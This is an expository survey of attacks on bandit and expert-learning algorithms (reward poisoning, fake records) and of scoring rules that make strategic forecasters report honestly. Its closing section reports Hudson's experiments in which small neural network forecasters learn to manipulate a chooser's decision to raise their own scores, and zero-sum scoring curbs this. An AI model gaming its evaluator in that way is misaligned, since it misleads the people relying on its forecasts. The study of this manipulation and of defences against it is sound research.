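Rules designed for stable payoffs can be steered with especially small changes to the reported outcomes. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies UCB and epsilon-greedy, which takes the option with the best average except for occasional random picks that become rarer over time. The paper proves that an attacker can make either rule take a chosen inferior option in almost every round, while the total amount of alteration grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know the options' true values in advance.

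The logarithm arises because both rules try an option that looks bad only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, and the attacker alters payoffs only in those rounds. Raising the target's payoffs instead would mean altering almost every round. With ten options and a typical setting of the attack, Jun and colleagues' bound for UCB allows about 760 rounds out of 10,000 on the other nine options, and about 1,140 out of a million. The share of rounds the attacker has to alter therefore shrinks the longer the rule runs. However, the theorem doesn't limit the size of a single alteration, so some altered payoffs could look absurd.

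An attacker has to alter the losses more to steer EXP3. Ma and Zhou tested it on two options, one with a loss of 0 in every round and the other with a loss of 1, the highest possible. The attacker wanted EXP3 to choose the second option, but could change only the loss EXP3 was about to see and had to keep it between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, EXP3 chose the second option 0.81% of the time without an attack and 92.4% of the time under attack. The attacker changed the loss by an average of 0.11 per round.

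They also tested ExpRb, a hardened variant of EXP3 that the chooser sets up for a given total amount of alteration, $\Phi$. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Rule | Alteration it was set up for ($\Phi$) | Actual alteration | Rounds on the bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | none | 114,000 | 92.4% |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 140,000 | 89.7% |
| ExpRb | about 15,800 | 362,000 | 66.5% |
| ExpRb | about 251,000 | 515,000 | 50.7% |

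These results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee, because the attacker exceeded the planned amount every time. They do show how weak the protection is. Ignoring constant factors, ExpRb's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{KT\ln K} + K\,\Phi \ln T.$$

For the last row, the second term is about 6.9 million, although nobody can lose more than a million in this test. The 50.7% in that row is about what a coin toss would give. ExpRb resists the attacker there mostly by learning very little from the reported outcomes, which would also make it a poor rule when nobody is cheating.

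The attacker has to alter the losses more when the target is as bad as possible. When the target's loss was 0.5 instead of 1, EXP3 chose it in 98.5% of a million rounds, and the average alteration was about 0.01. Ma and Zhou prove that the total alteration their attack makes against EXP3 over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average per round shrinks as the run gets longer. When the target's loss was 1, the average fell from 0.42 over 1,000 rounds to 0.11 over a million.

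### Fake records

Few attackers can change what genuine customers report, but many can open fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add records. In its test of Thompson sampling, ten options had average payoffs from 0.45 to 0.9, and the attacker tried to make the algorithm choose the worst one. After about 18 fake records, Thompson sampling chose that option in 99.99% of a million rounds.

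Thompson sampling limits how often a distrusted hypothesis can determine the choice, but false records change what the chooser believes. Once the nine better options look bad enough, Thompson sampling almost never picks them, so it gets almost none of the genuine payoffs that could correct the mistake. UCB has the same weakness because its bonus for a neglected option grows so slowly. If an option has 14 records and its average is three standard deviations below the target's, the bonus takes about 1.2 million rounds to close the gap.

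The figure of 18 fake records is less alarming than it sounds, because a simple check for impossible values would have caught them. There were about two for each of the nine better options, which already had 14 genuine records each. To outweigh those 14 so completely, each fake payoff would have to be below −10, while genuine payoffs in this test were almost all between 0.3 and 1.1. Timing also mattered, since Thompson sampling chose the target only 0.01% of the time when the experimenters added the same number of fake records at random times.

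The attacker needs many more fake records if each one must look valid. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the target's true value is 0.45, and the chooser uses UCB with the usual settings. UCB adds a bonus even to an option whose records are all zeros, and that bonus stays below 0.45 for a million rounds only if the option has at least 154 records. Nine such options need about 1,400 records in total.

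*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can plant valid records only before the system starts running, and who wants to promote the hardest target, an option worth almost nothing. The attacker must then plant good records for the target as well as bad ones for its rivals. The bad records keep their effect because the rule stops trying the rivals, but genuine bad results for the target keep coming in and dilute the good records. For ten options and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives about 124,000 planted records for UCB, two-thirds of them good records for the target. A similar attack on Thompson sampling takes about 161,000.

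They tested this on film ratings, with *Glitter* as the target. Only 11 of its 669 ratings were favourable. After they planted fake ratings, both UCB and Thompson sampling recommended *Glitter* in every round of every run. But each film started with only five genuine ratings, and both rules gave every rating equal weight. A site with thousands of old ratings, or one that gave less weight to new accounts, would be harder to manipulate.

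The 2025 paper also suggests continuing to collect genuine records on every option as a defence. If those arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to add fakes at a steady rate too. A chooser could arrange this by picking at random in 1% of rounds. With the ten options worth 0.45 to 0.9, it would lose about 2,250 points over a million rounds, compared with 450,000 if it were stuck on the worst option. This defence doesn't help against an attacker who can also alter the genuine records, unless the chooser gets the results of its random picks through a channel the attacker can't reach.

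### Guarantees that depend on the amount of corruption

Some rules guarantee a limit on regret that grows with the total corruption $C$, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's payoff. Ito's comparison of the two versions of regret gives a simple guarantee of this kind. For the ten channels, EXP3's regret measured with the recorded payoffs is at most 679, and its true regret is at most $2C$ higher. If $C$ is 100, the transmitter's true regret is at most 879.

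No rule can avoid some dependence on $C$. Suppose one of two options always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the chooser doesn't know which is which. For the first $2C$ rounds, an adversary changes both recorded payoffs to 0.5.

1. Each change is 0.5, so the total corruption over those rounds is $C$.
2. The record looks the same whichever option is better, so the chooser takes option A equally often, on average, in both cases. Call this number $x$.
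3. If B is better, the chooser makes $x$ mistakes, and if A is better, it makes $2C - x$.
4. These add up to $2C$, so in one of the two cases the chooser makes at least $C$ mistakes, each of which costs 1.

With $C = 100$, any rule can lose at least 100 in the first 200 rounds. If $C$ is half the number of rounds or more, the adversary can hide the truth for the whole game.

The spy's success is consistent with the guarantee of $679 + 2C$, even though she forged at most 1,358 receipts, because $C$ also counts the changes she was ready to make to channels that the transmitter didn't use. She would have forged a receipt for any of the nine good channels in any slot, so $C$ is 10,000, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Under bandit feedback, an attacker who sees the choice first can do a lot of harm while altering few outcomes. Both papers on fake data point out that rules built to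 withstand corruption usually assume an adversary who can't see the choice first.

A chooser rarely knows $C$ in advance. According to the 2026 paper, Lykouris and colleagues showed in 2018 that a rule for stable payoffs can have a guarantee that depends on the amount of corruption, even when the rule isn't given $C$. Other rules need an estimate of $C$. If alterations to an option's record add up to at most $\bar C$, then after $n$ tries they shift its average by at most $\bar C/n$. A chooser can add an allowance of that size to each option's estimate so that it doesn't give up on a good option whose reported outcomes someone has lowered. With $\bar C = 10$, the allowance is 1 after ten tries and 0.1 after a hundred.

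### How the defences perform

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) compared several defences with ordinary rules. In each test, a chooser picked among five options for 500 rounds. The options' average payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and individual payoffs varied around them with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker altered the payoff in 40% of rounds by adding an amount that was fixed for each option. The experimenters trained a separate attacker against each rule to do as much damage as possible within a limit on the size of the alterations.

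The table gives the true regret over 500 rounds, averaged over ten runs. Choosing uniformly at random would give a regret of about 167. Robust Thompson sampling is ordinary Thompson sampling with an allowance for corruption. Trimmed-mean UCB drops the lowest 40% and the highest 40% of each option's payoffs and uses the average of the rest. The last row shows a small transformer trained against simulated attackers. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in language models.

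| Rule | Honest outcomes | Random alterations | Attacker trained against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained transformer | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Thompson sampling was the best rule when the reported outcomes were true, but a trained attacker made its regret more than ten times larger. The robust version did hardly any better even after tuning, and the difference of 1.8 is well within the margin of error. It did worse than the ordinary version with either of the settings its inventors recommend. One of those settings was a $\bar C$ of about 120, the actual amount of corruption. An allowance of $120/n$ is still 1.2 after a hundred tries, which is more than the whole range of the options' average payoffs, so it outweighs what the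 chooser has learned. The figures in the table use $\bar C = 0.5$, which the experimenters found by trying different values in their own tests. A chooser facing a real attacker can't do that, because it never sees the true payoffs.

Trimming helped more. It reduced regret from 88.1 to 79.4 against the attacker trained on ordinary UCB, and did no worse when the outcomes were honest. But its protection is limited if an attacker makes 40% of an option's payoffs extremely low. Trimming removes all of those, along with the highest 40%, which are all genuine. That leaves the lowest third of the genuine payoffs, whose average is about 0.33 below the true average in these tests. The best option was typically only about 0.17 better than the second best, so this error is easily enough to reverse their order. An ordinary average is even worse, because a large enough false payoff can move it by any amount.

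The transformer did far better than the other rules against trained attackers, but it had large advantages. During training, it saw the same kinds of options and attacks as in the tests, and the experimenters told it which option was best. Against random alterations, which it hadn't trained on, it had the highest regret of the five. It also did badly against an attacker that adapted its alterations during the 500 rounds, with a regret of about 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to about 37, but raised the regret with honest outcomes to about 21. A chooser can prepare well for a kind of attack it expects, but this preparation makes it do worse when the attack is different or doesn't come.

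### Learning from a mostly dishonest crowd

The defences described so far treat every record alike, but the chooser often knows who supplied each one, as when customers rate their purchases on a website. Paul Christiano studied how honest users can share their experience when most of the other users may be lying.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) describes a setting where one user arrives each round and must follow one of $M$ experts. The user then sees how every expert's advice would have turned out for them, and may post these results for others to read. Honest users post the truth, but dishonest ones can post anything, so each user can fully trust only their own results. The goal is for the honest users together to do nearly as well as if they had all followed the single expert who was best for them as a group.

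If the honest users could identify one another, they could pool their results and run multiplicative weights. Without that knowledge, a system could consider every possible set of honest users, but with 1,000 users there are $2^{1000}$ sets. Christiano's method avoids enumerating these sets by keeping a weight for each expert and a separate "readiness" for each pair of expert and user.

1. When a user needs advice, the system picks an expert with probability proportional to the expert's weight times its readiness for that user.
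2. After the user reports the results, the system raises an expert's readiness for that user if the expert did better than the system's own choice, and lowers it otherwise.
3. It changes the expert's overall weight in the same direction, but only in proportion to that readiness.

If a liar keeps reporting that the best expert gives terrible advice, the expert's readiness for the liar soon falls close to zero, and the liar's complaints then hardly affect the expert's weight. A liar can also raise a bad expert's weight by praising it. Some honest users will then get bad advice, but each of them soon reduces that expert's readiness for themselves.

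Suppose each user makes 100 choices and there are a million experts. Ignoring constant factors and a smaller term, a user who learned alone would have a regret of about $\sqrt{100 \ln 10^6}$, or 37. Sharing among 100 honest users would reduce this to about 4 each. Adding 900 dishonest users would raise it to about 18, which is still about half the regret of learning alone. Christiano proves that adding users never makes the honest ones much worse off, even if the newcomers are hostile and outnumber them.

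With only ten experts, sharing would bring no benefit in this example. A user alone would have a regret of about 15, while the bound for sharing is about 18. When one user in ten is honest, the crowd could contain ten groups that each recommend a different expert, and finding which group to believe is as hard as finding the best of ten experts directly. Sharing data in a mostly dishonest crowd therefore helps only when there are many more experts than groups.

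*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes an earlier model in which users can harm one another directly. In each round, two users meet and decide whether to interact, and each learns only their own payoff. For example, Alice can do Bob a favour that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by slightly more on average, but often gives him nothing. If Bob says he got nothing, other users can't tell whether the favour happened to be worthless, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

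Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned by interacting only with one another. Under his protocol, each dishonest user reduces that total by an amount of order $k^{2/3}$, where $k$ is the average number of interactions per user. He also proves that no protocol can keep the loss per dishonest user below order $k^{1/2}$. This limit exists because chance typically shifts the total payoff from $k$ interactions by about $\sqrt{k}$, so a dishonest user who takes no more than that looks like an honest but unlucky partner.

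Ignoring constant factors, a cheat could take about 100 over 1,000 interactions under the protocol, compared with an unavoidable 32. Over a million interactions, the figures are 10,000 and 1,000. The damage per interaction shrinks as the community gains experience. If the share of honest users stays the same, each honest user's loss doesn't depend on the community's size.

The protocol can take very long to pay off when most users are dishonest. If a fraction $\alpha$ of users are honest and a favour produces a net gain of $\varepsilon$ on average, the guaranteed payoff for each honest user is

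$$\alpha\varepsilon k - \frac{\rho k^{2/3}}{\alpha},$$

up to a constant factor in the second term, where $\rho$ is the value of a favour that succeeds. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\rho$ is 4 and the missing constant is 1. With half of the users honest, the guarantee becomes positive after about 4,100 interactions per user. With a tenth of them honest, it takes 64 million.

The damage limit also applies per dishonest user, so it offers little protection if one person can open thousands of accounts. The 2014 protocol assumes that the system can verify identities. Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, gives another way to limit the damage when users form a network of acquaintances. Its bounds can be much smaller when there are few links between honest and dishonest users. This helps against fake accounts because a manipulator can create any number of them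 but can't easily get honest people to befriend them.

### When honest data are a minority

A chooser can often estimate the truth directly, for example by taking the median, when more than half of the data are honest, but not when only a minority are. Suppose a hospital finds 1,000 reviews of a records system, of which 300 are honest and average 3 out of 10. Liars write the other 700, and they can make 300 of them average 6 and another 300 average 9, with the same spread as the honest reviews. The hospital then can't tell from the reviews which of the three groups is honest.

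*List-decodable learning* gives the chooser several answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. The hospital can look for every group of at least 300 reviews that could plausibly have come from honest customers. At most three such groups can exist without overlapping, because four would need 1,200 reviews. The hospital's list is therefore 3, 6 and 9. In general, if a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is honest, the list must have room for about $1/\alpha$ answers, since the liars can imitate the honest group that many times. For many kinds of data, including data with many measurements per record, some methods keep the list's length within a fixed power of $1/\alpha$, however much data there is.

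A few trusted reviews can then settle which answer is right. Suppose the hospital contacts four other hospitals that it trusts, and honest scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of the four scores then has a standard error of 0.75. If the true value is 3, the hospital would mistakenly choose 6 only if the average were above 4.5, which is two standard errors too high and happens about 2% of the time. With nine trusted scores, the risk falls to about 0.1%.

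The untrusted reviews are still useful. Four trusted scores alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.75. Once the hospital has used them to identify the right group, it can average that group's 300 honest reviews, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 if no liars have mixed in. Choosing between a few candidates takes far less trusted data than estimating the answer from trusted data alone. Christiano's users do something similar when they each use their own experience as a small set of trusted data to decide which part of the crowd to believe.

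Liars who know this method can try to make their answer hard to distinguish from the true one. If they write 300 reviews that average 3.3 instead of 6, four trusted scores aren't enough to reliably tell the two groups apart. But a hospital that believes the wrong group overestimates the system by only 0.3 points.

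## Sources that shape their reports to gain influence or steer the choice

Even when nobody falsifies the outcomes, a strategic source may misreport to gain influence over later decisions or to steer the current one. The chooser can sometimes remove these motives by changing how it scores the reports.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a hospital asks a forecaster for the probability that its new records system will be running by June, and he believes it is 60%. The hospital scores his report $p$ as $1-(r-p)^2$, where $r$ is 1 if the system is running and 0 if it isn't, and pays him £1,000 times the score. If his belief is $b$, the expected value of the squared error is

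$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2.$$

His report affects only the last term, which is smallest when $p = b$. He expects £760 if he reports 60% and £670 if he reports 90%.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for forecasts under which forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. The quadratic score above and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

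Other reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the hospital deducts the absolute error $|r-p|$ instead of its square, the expected deduction is

$$b(1-p) + (1-b)p = b + (1-2b)p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so it is lowest at one end. The forecaster should report 0 if his belief is below 50% and 1 if it is above. With a belief of 60%, he would report 1 and expect £600, instead of the £520 he would expect from reporting 60%.

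### Sources that want weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study sources who want as much weight as possible in a learning rule such as weighted majority. If the rule shrinks a source's weight in proportion to its loss, the source does best by minimizing its expected loss. Under absolute loss, this means a source who believes an event has a 49% chance reports 0. Doing so lowers its expected loss only from 0.4998 to 0.49, but it can harm the chooser much more. If a second source is certain that the event will happen, the two beliefs average 74.5%, but the reports of 0 and 1 average 50%.

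The problem is realistic, since FiveThirtyEight was rating pollsters mainly by absolute error at the time. It disappears under quadratic loss, because the standard update is then a proper scoring rule. Honesty is best even for a group of sources who coordinate their reports to maximize their total weight, because the group's expected total is the sum of its members' expected weights, and each member maximizes its own by being honest.

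A chooser that cares about absolute loss can't fully solve the problem by scoring sources another way. Suppose it updates the weights by quadratic loss to keep the sources honest. For 1,000 rounds, source 1 reports 0.5, source 2 reports 0 and source 3 reports 1, and sources 2 and 3 are each right half the time. All three have a total absolute loss of 500, but source 1 has a quadratic loss of 250 and the others have 500 each, so source 1 ends up with nearly all the weight. If source 1 then reports the wrong outcome with certainty for 250 rounds while source 2 is right, source 1 still has the larger weight for almost the whole time. The chooser loses nearly 250 more than source 2, and this regret increases in proportion if both periods grow by the same factor.

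Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove more generally that, under absolute loss, no natural randomized rule has regret that vanishes as a share of the number of rounds, whether or not honest reporting is each source's best strategy under the rule. Regret here compares the chooser's loss with the loss the best source's actual beliefs would have produced, because its reports may hide better information. The best truthful randomized rule they found has an expected loss of at most 2.62 times the best source's in the long run, compared with a multiplier close to 1 when the sources can be assumed honest.

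Their best truthful deterministic rule guarantees a multiplier of about 3.41. The standard rule comes close to 2 with honest sources but can reach 4 when sources misreport. To see where the 4 comes from, suppose two sources always report 0 and 1, and the chooser is wrong in all 100 rounds. One of the sources is wrong at most 50 times. If its true belief was very close to 50% whenever its report was wrong, and it was rightly certain the rest of the time, its beliefs have a total loss of about 25, a quarter of the chooser's 100. In their simulations, the truthful rules also had much lower regret than the standard ones.

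### Sources that want a larger share

A source cares mostly about its weight relative to other sources' weights, since doubling every weight would give nobody more influence. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that a source wants to maximize its share of the total weight, which is the probability that the chooser follows it. Under this assumption, ordinary multiplicative weights no longer guarantees that truthful reporting is a source's best strategy, even with quadratic loss.

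Suppose ten sources start with equal weights, and a loss of 1 halves a source's weight. Nine of them report 0, while the tenth thinks the event has a 50% chance. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so whatever weight the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. A low loss therefore matters more to the tenth source in that case, and it gains by reporting a probability above 50%. It expects a share of 12.57% if it reports 50%, and 12.66% if it reports about 62%.

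The gain over an honest report of 50% is small, but Freeman and colleagues found an update that removes it altogether. If source $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss weighted by the shares, the source's next share is

$$\pi_i\big(1 - \eta(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\big).$$

The new shares add up to 1, so the chooser doesn't have to rescale them. Each source's next share is linear in its own loss, so under any proper loss between 0 and 1, a source gets its largest expected share by reporting its belief. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ sources. For ten sources and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 303, compared with 107 for multiplicative weights when sources are honest. On data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, the two rules had almost the same regret.

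This guarantee assumes that a source cares only about its share in the next round. A pollster is more likely to care about its reputation over several elections, or about being ranked first at the end.

### Sources that look further ahead

Contests that reward only the top scorer give forecasters especially bad incentives. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she reports 0% or 100%, she has an even chance of winning. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle admitted to skewing his predictions.

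The contest applies argmax to the sources, so a small change in a report can change who wins. Multiplicative weights responds more smoothly. With a low learning rate $\eta$, one report barely changes the total weight, so a source's share is nearly linear in its score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under the quadratic score, any report more than $4\eta$ away from the source's belief is worse for that source than some other report, whatever its rivals do. This holds for sources that care about any combination of future rounds, if they treat the events as independent and don't revise their beliefs after seeing other reports.

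With ten sources, 10,000 rounds and the learning rate used in the proof, no sensible source would shade a report by more than about 0.02. The regret against the best source's beliefs is at most $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln n}$ for $n$ sources and $T$ rounds, or about 960 here. This bound grows at the same rate as the bound for honest sources but is about nine times as large. Sources may still waste effort working out how to shade their reports slightly.

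*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that is exactly truthful for far-sighted sources and still has vanishing average regret. It works for any strictly proper loss between 0 and 1. Before each new round, the chooser does the following:

1. For every past round, pick one of the $N$ sources at random.
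2. Give that source a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round.
3. Follow the source with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.

The chooser discards the points afterwards and holds all the lotteries again before the next round.

The lottery makes a source's chance of winning depend on its loss in a straight line, which a contest for the top score doesn't do. A source's report in a given round matters only if the lottery picks that source for that round, in which case none of its rivals can get a point. A penalty point then lowers its chance of winning by some amount $V$, which depends only on what happens in the other rounds. The possible penalty therefore costs the source

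$$\frac{V}{N}\left(\frac12 + \frac{\ell}{4}\right)$$

in its chance of winning. To keep this cost low, it needs a low expected loss, and under a strictly proper loss it gets that by reporting its belief.

Picking only one source per past round is essential to keeping reports honest. If every source could get a point against it for the same round, avoiding a point would be worth more to a source when its close rivals also avoided theirs. Whether they do depends on the outcome being forecast, so a source could gain by doing better under one outcome at the expense of the other. Komiyama and colleagues prove that honesty can fail in this version even with two sources and two rounds.

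The argument also holds only if each source believes that the rounds, including its rivals' reports in them, are independent of one another. Suppose a source thinks that a rival who does badly in round 1 will keep doing badly, and that otherwise the rival is unbeatable. The source's own round-1 score then matters only if the rival does badly, so it should report what it would believe if it knew that the rival had done badly. Real sources learn about their rivals this way, so the assumption is strong.

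Exact honesty also slows learning, because the chooser uses only one source's loss from each past round. The regret grows with $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for honest sources. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly truthful rule has regret of at least order $\sqrt{TN}$, but they haven't proved it.

Frongillo and colleagues found a similar drawback in an older lottery for contests with a single winner. With one perfect forecaster and 99 hopeless ones, the perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning the point for each event, while each of the others has almost a 1% chance. The table uses their bounds to show how many events are enough, in a contest with 100 forecasters, to have a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

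| Method | Assumed behaviour | Events that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the top score | honest | 1,520 |
| Multiplicative weights | nearly honest, as proved | 166,000 |
| Lottery | exactly honest, as proved | 444,000 |

These are upper limits, and the real requirements could be far lower. But the Kaggle contest had only the equivalent of 2,278 events, so neither guarantee for strategic forecasters would have been useful there.

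The lottery's reward for honesty can also be very small. If the forecaster with a belief of 60% now competes against nine others under quadratic loss, he expects a 5.6% chance of a penalty point for that round if he is honest and a 5.8% chance if he reports 90%. A small outside incentive to exaggerate could outweigh that difference.

### Forecasts that decide what the chooser does

A source may want to steer the choice even if it doesn't care which option is chosen. Suppose a company will launch one of two products, and product 1 has a 50% chance of success while product 2 has a 25% chance. A forecaster knows these chances and reports a probability of success for each product, and the company launches the one with the higher report. It then pays him by the log score of his forecast for that product, since it never finds out how the other would have done. The numbers come from an example by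 Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

| Report on product 1 | Report on product 2 | Product launched | Forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1 | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | 2 | −0.562 |

The forecaster earns $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$ if he reports honestly. If he understates product 1, the company launches product 2, and he earns $0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 = -0.562$. The lie halves the company's chance of success, but he is not penalized for it because the company never tests his forecast for product 1.

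The log score is strictly proper for each product separately. But even an honest forecaster scores better on predictable outcomes, so he prefers the company to launch the more predictable product. He would most like it to launch a product that was certain to fail, because he could forecast the failure perfectly and get the best possible score, 0. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the chooser always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster leads the chooser to the right option.

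Paying sources only for improving a forecast doesn't help either. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders revise public forecasts for each option and the organizer cancels all bets on the options it doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two investments. The current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a 40% chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third.

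If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. But if she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. Her expected payment for correcting the solar forecast is then 2/9 under their quadratic score, and the company has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

### Giving every option a chance

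Chen and colleagues repair the incentive by randomizing. The chooser takes each option $a$ with some probability $\pi(a)$ above zero, then divides the forecaster's score for that option by $\pi(a)$. If his expected score on option $a$ would be $S_a$, his expected payment is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{S_a}{\pi(a)} = \sum_a S_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, as they do in EXP3's estimates. The forecaster can no longer gain by making one option more likely to be chosen, so he maximizes his score for each option separately by reporting honestly. In the product example, he now scores −1.255 in total if he is honest and −1.479 if he lies.

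Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. Dividing the mark by the question's chance of selection makes every question equally worth studying. They also prove that every option in a market of this kind must have some chance of being chosen, because a forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an option that the chooser will never test.

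If the company launches product 2 with a probability of 1%, its chance of a successful launch falls only from 50% to 49.75%. The payments are a bigger problem. If the company pays £1,000 per point of the quadratic score, an honest forecaster gets about £758 when it launches product 1. When it launches product 2, he gets £43,750 if the product succeeds and £93,750 if it fails. His expected payment is about £1,560, and more than half of that comes from the 1% chance that the company launches product 2.

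Lowering the chance of choosing a bad option makes the choice safer but the rare payments larger. At a chance of one in 10,000, the two payments for product 2 would be £4.4 million and £9.4 million. The company could reduce every payment, but that would also reduce the reward for accuracy. A forecaster who dislikes risk, or who doubts that the company could pay, may not respond to the incentive as the calculation assumes.

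The company also has to launch product 2 if the draw selects it, even though it now knows that product 1 is better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment may not be credible. A company might accept a slightly worse product, but a hospital could hardly adopt a plan that it expects will lose patient records. If the forecaster doesn't believe the chooser will ever take the bad option, he has the same reason to lie as before.

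The chooser needn't announce the probabilities in advance, as long as forecasters believe that every option will have some chance and that the chooser will divide the scores correctly. It could therefore read the forecasts before setting the probabilities and give a terrible option a tiny chance. But someone has to make the draw honestly, and Hudson points out that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

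### Paying in shares of the outcome

The chooser can keep argmax if it pays for good results instead of accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a chooser who asks one expert for a recommendation and always follows it. An expert who receives a share of the resulting value wants to recommend the best option.

The chooser can also learn how good the expert thinks that option is by selling him shares at a rising price. Suppose a hospital's consultant has no secret commission and knows that plan B is worth 7 and plan C is worth 3. Each share pays £100 per point of the chosen plan's true value. If he says the plan is worth $v$, he gets $v$ shares for a total price of £$50v^2$.

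| Plan recommended | Value stated | Shares pay | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | £4,900 | £2,450 | £2,450 |
| B | 10 | £7,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 |
| C | 3 | £900 | £450 | £450 |
| C | 10 | £3,000 | £5,000 | −£2,000 |

He does best by recommending plan B and stating its value correctly. Exaggerating makes him buy shares for more than they are worth.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an expected value is essentially all the chooser can get in this way. If the chooser also rewards the expert for describing the risks accurately, the expert can gain by recommending a worse option. Suppose the best option leads to four equally likely outcomes, while another leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under the quadratic score they use, an honest forecast earns 0.25 for the first option and 1 for the second, so an expert paid by that score would recommend the second. So the hospital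 could learn that plan B is worth 7 on average, but it couldn't pay for an honest estimate of the chance that plan B loses records.

With several experts, the chooser also has to stop anyone from betting against the project. An expert who profits when it goes badly has a reason to give bad advice.

Payment in shares requires the chooser to measure what the outcome is worth, which is easy for a company that cares only about profit. Hudson objects that it is often hard to write down everything a chooser values, and that the method can fail if the choice affects the chooser's values or its ability to report them honestly. For example, an expert paid according to the hospital's satisfaction survey would gain from a plan that improved only the survey results.

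### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps both argmax and ordinary forecasts by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster is paid its own score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. Choosing a more predictable option raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster's payment increases.

Suppose two forecasters both know the chances for the two products, and the company goes by the more favourable report on each product. If both understate product 1 at 20% and report product 2 honestly, the company launches product 2 and each forecaster gets 0. But either could switch to honestly reporting 50% for product 1. The company would then launch product 1, and that forecaster would score −0.693 against the other's −0.916, for a gain of 0.223.

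Overstating a bad option isn't stable either. If both forecasters give product 2 a 90% chance, the company launches it. One of them can then gain about 1.19 by switching to the true 25%. The company still launches the product because it goes by the other's 90%.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the chooser takes the best option and all forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for the other options may still be somewhat wrong, because nobody tests them. A chooser that is willing to randomize can reward honesty about several options while giving zero probability to those it would never accept. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all forecasters alike and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payments can give this guarantee.

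The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, since a chooser consults forecasters because it is uncertain. In the example with two investments, suppose one forecaster knows that solar has a one-third chance of profit, the other honestly believes the chance is two thirds, and both give wind 40%. The company will invest in solar whether it uses the more favourable report or averages the two, even though wind is more likely to be profitable. The better-informed forecaster gains from the other's error only if the company makes this mistake, so she has no reason to help prevent it.

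A contest between two forecasters also does little to discourage lying if they have the same owner. Their payments add up to zero whatever they report, so the owner loses nothing by having them both lie.

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions. A simulated chooser favoured the actions with better forecasts, and the training rewarded the networks for influencing that choice when that improved their scores. With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the actions the chooser took but less accurate about actions in general, and the chooser's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose both for the actions taken and for actions in general, and the chooser's results kept improving.

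In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the chooser. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. The experiments support the theory under favourable conditions. The competing forecasts differed only because training randomly switched off parts of the network, so neither forecaster had private knowledge to exploit.

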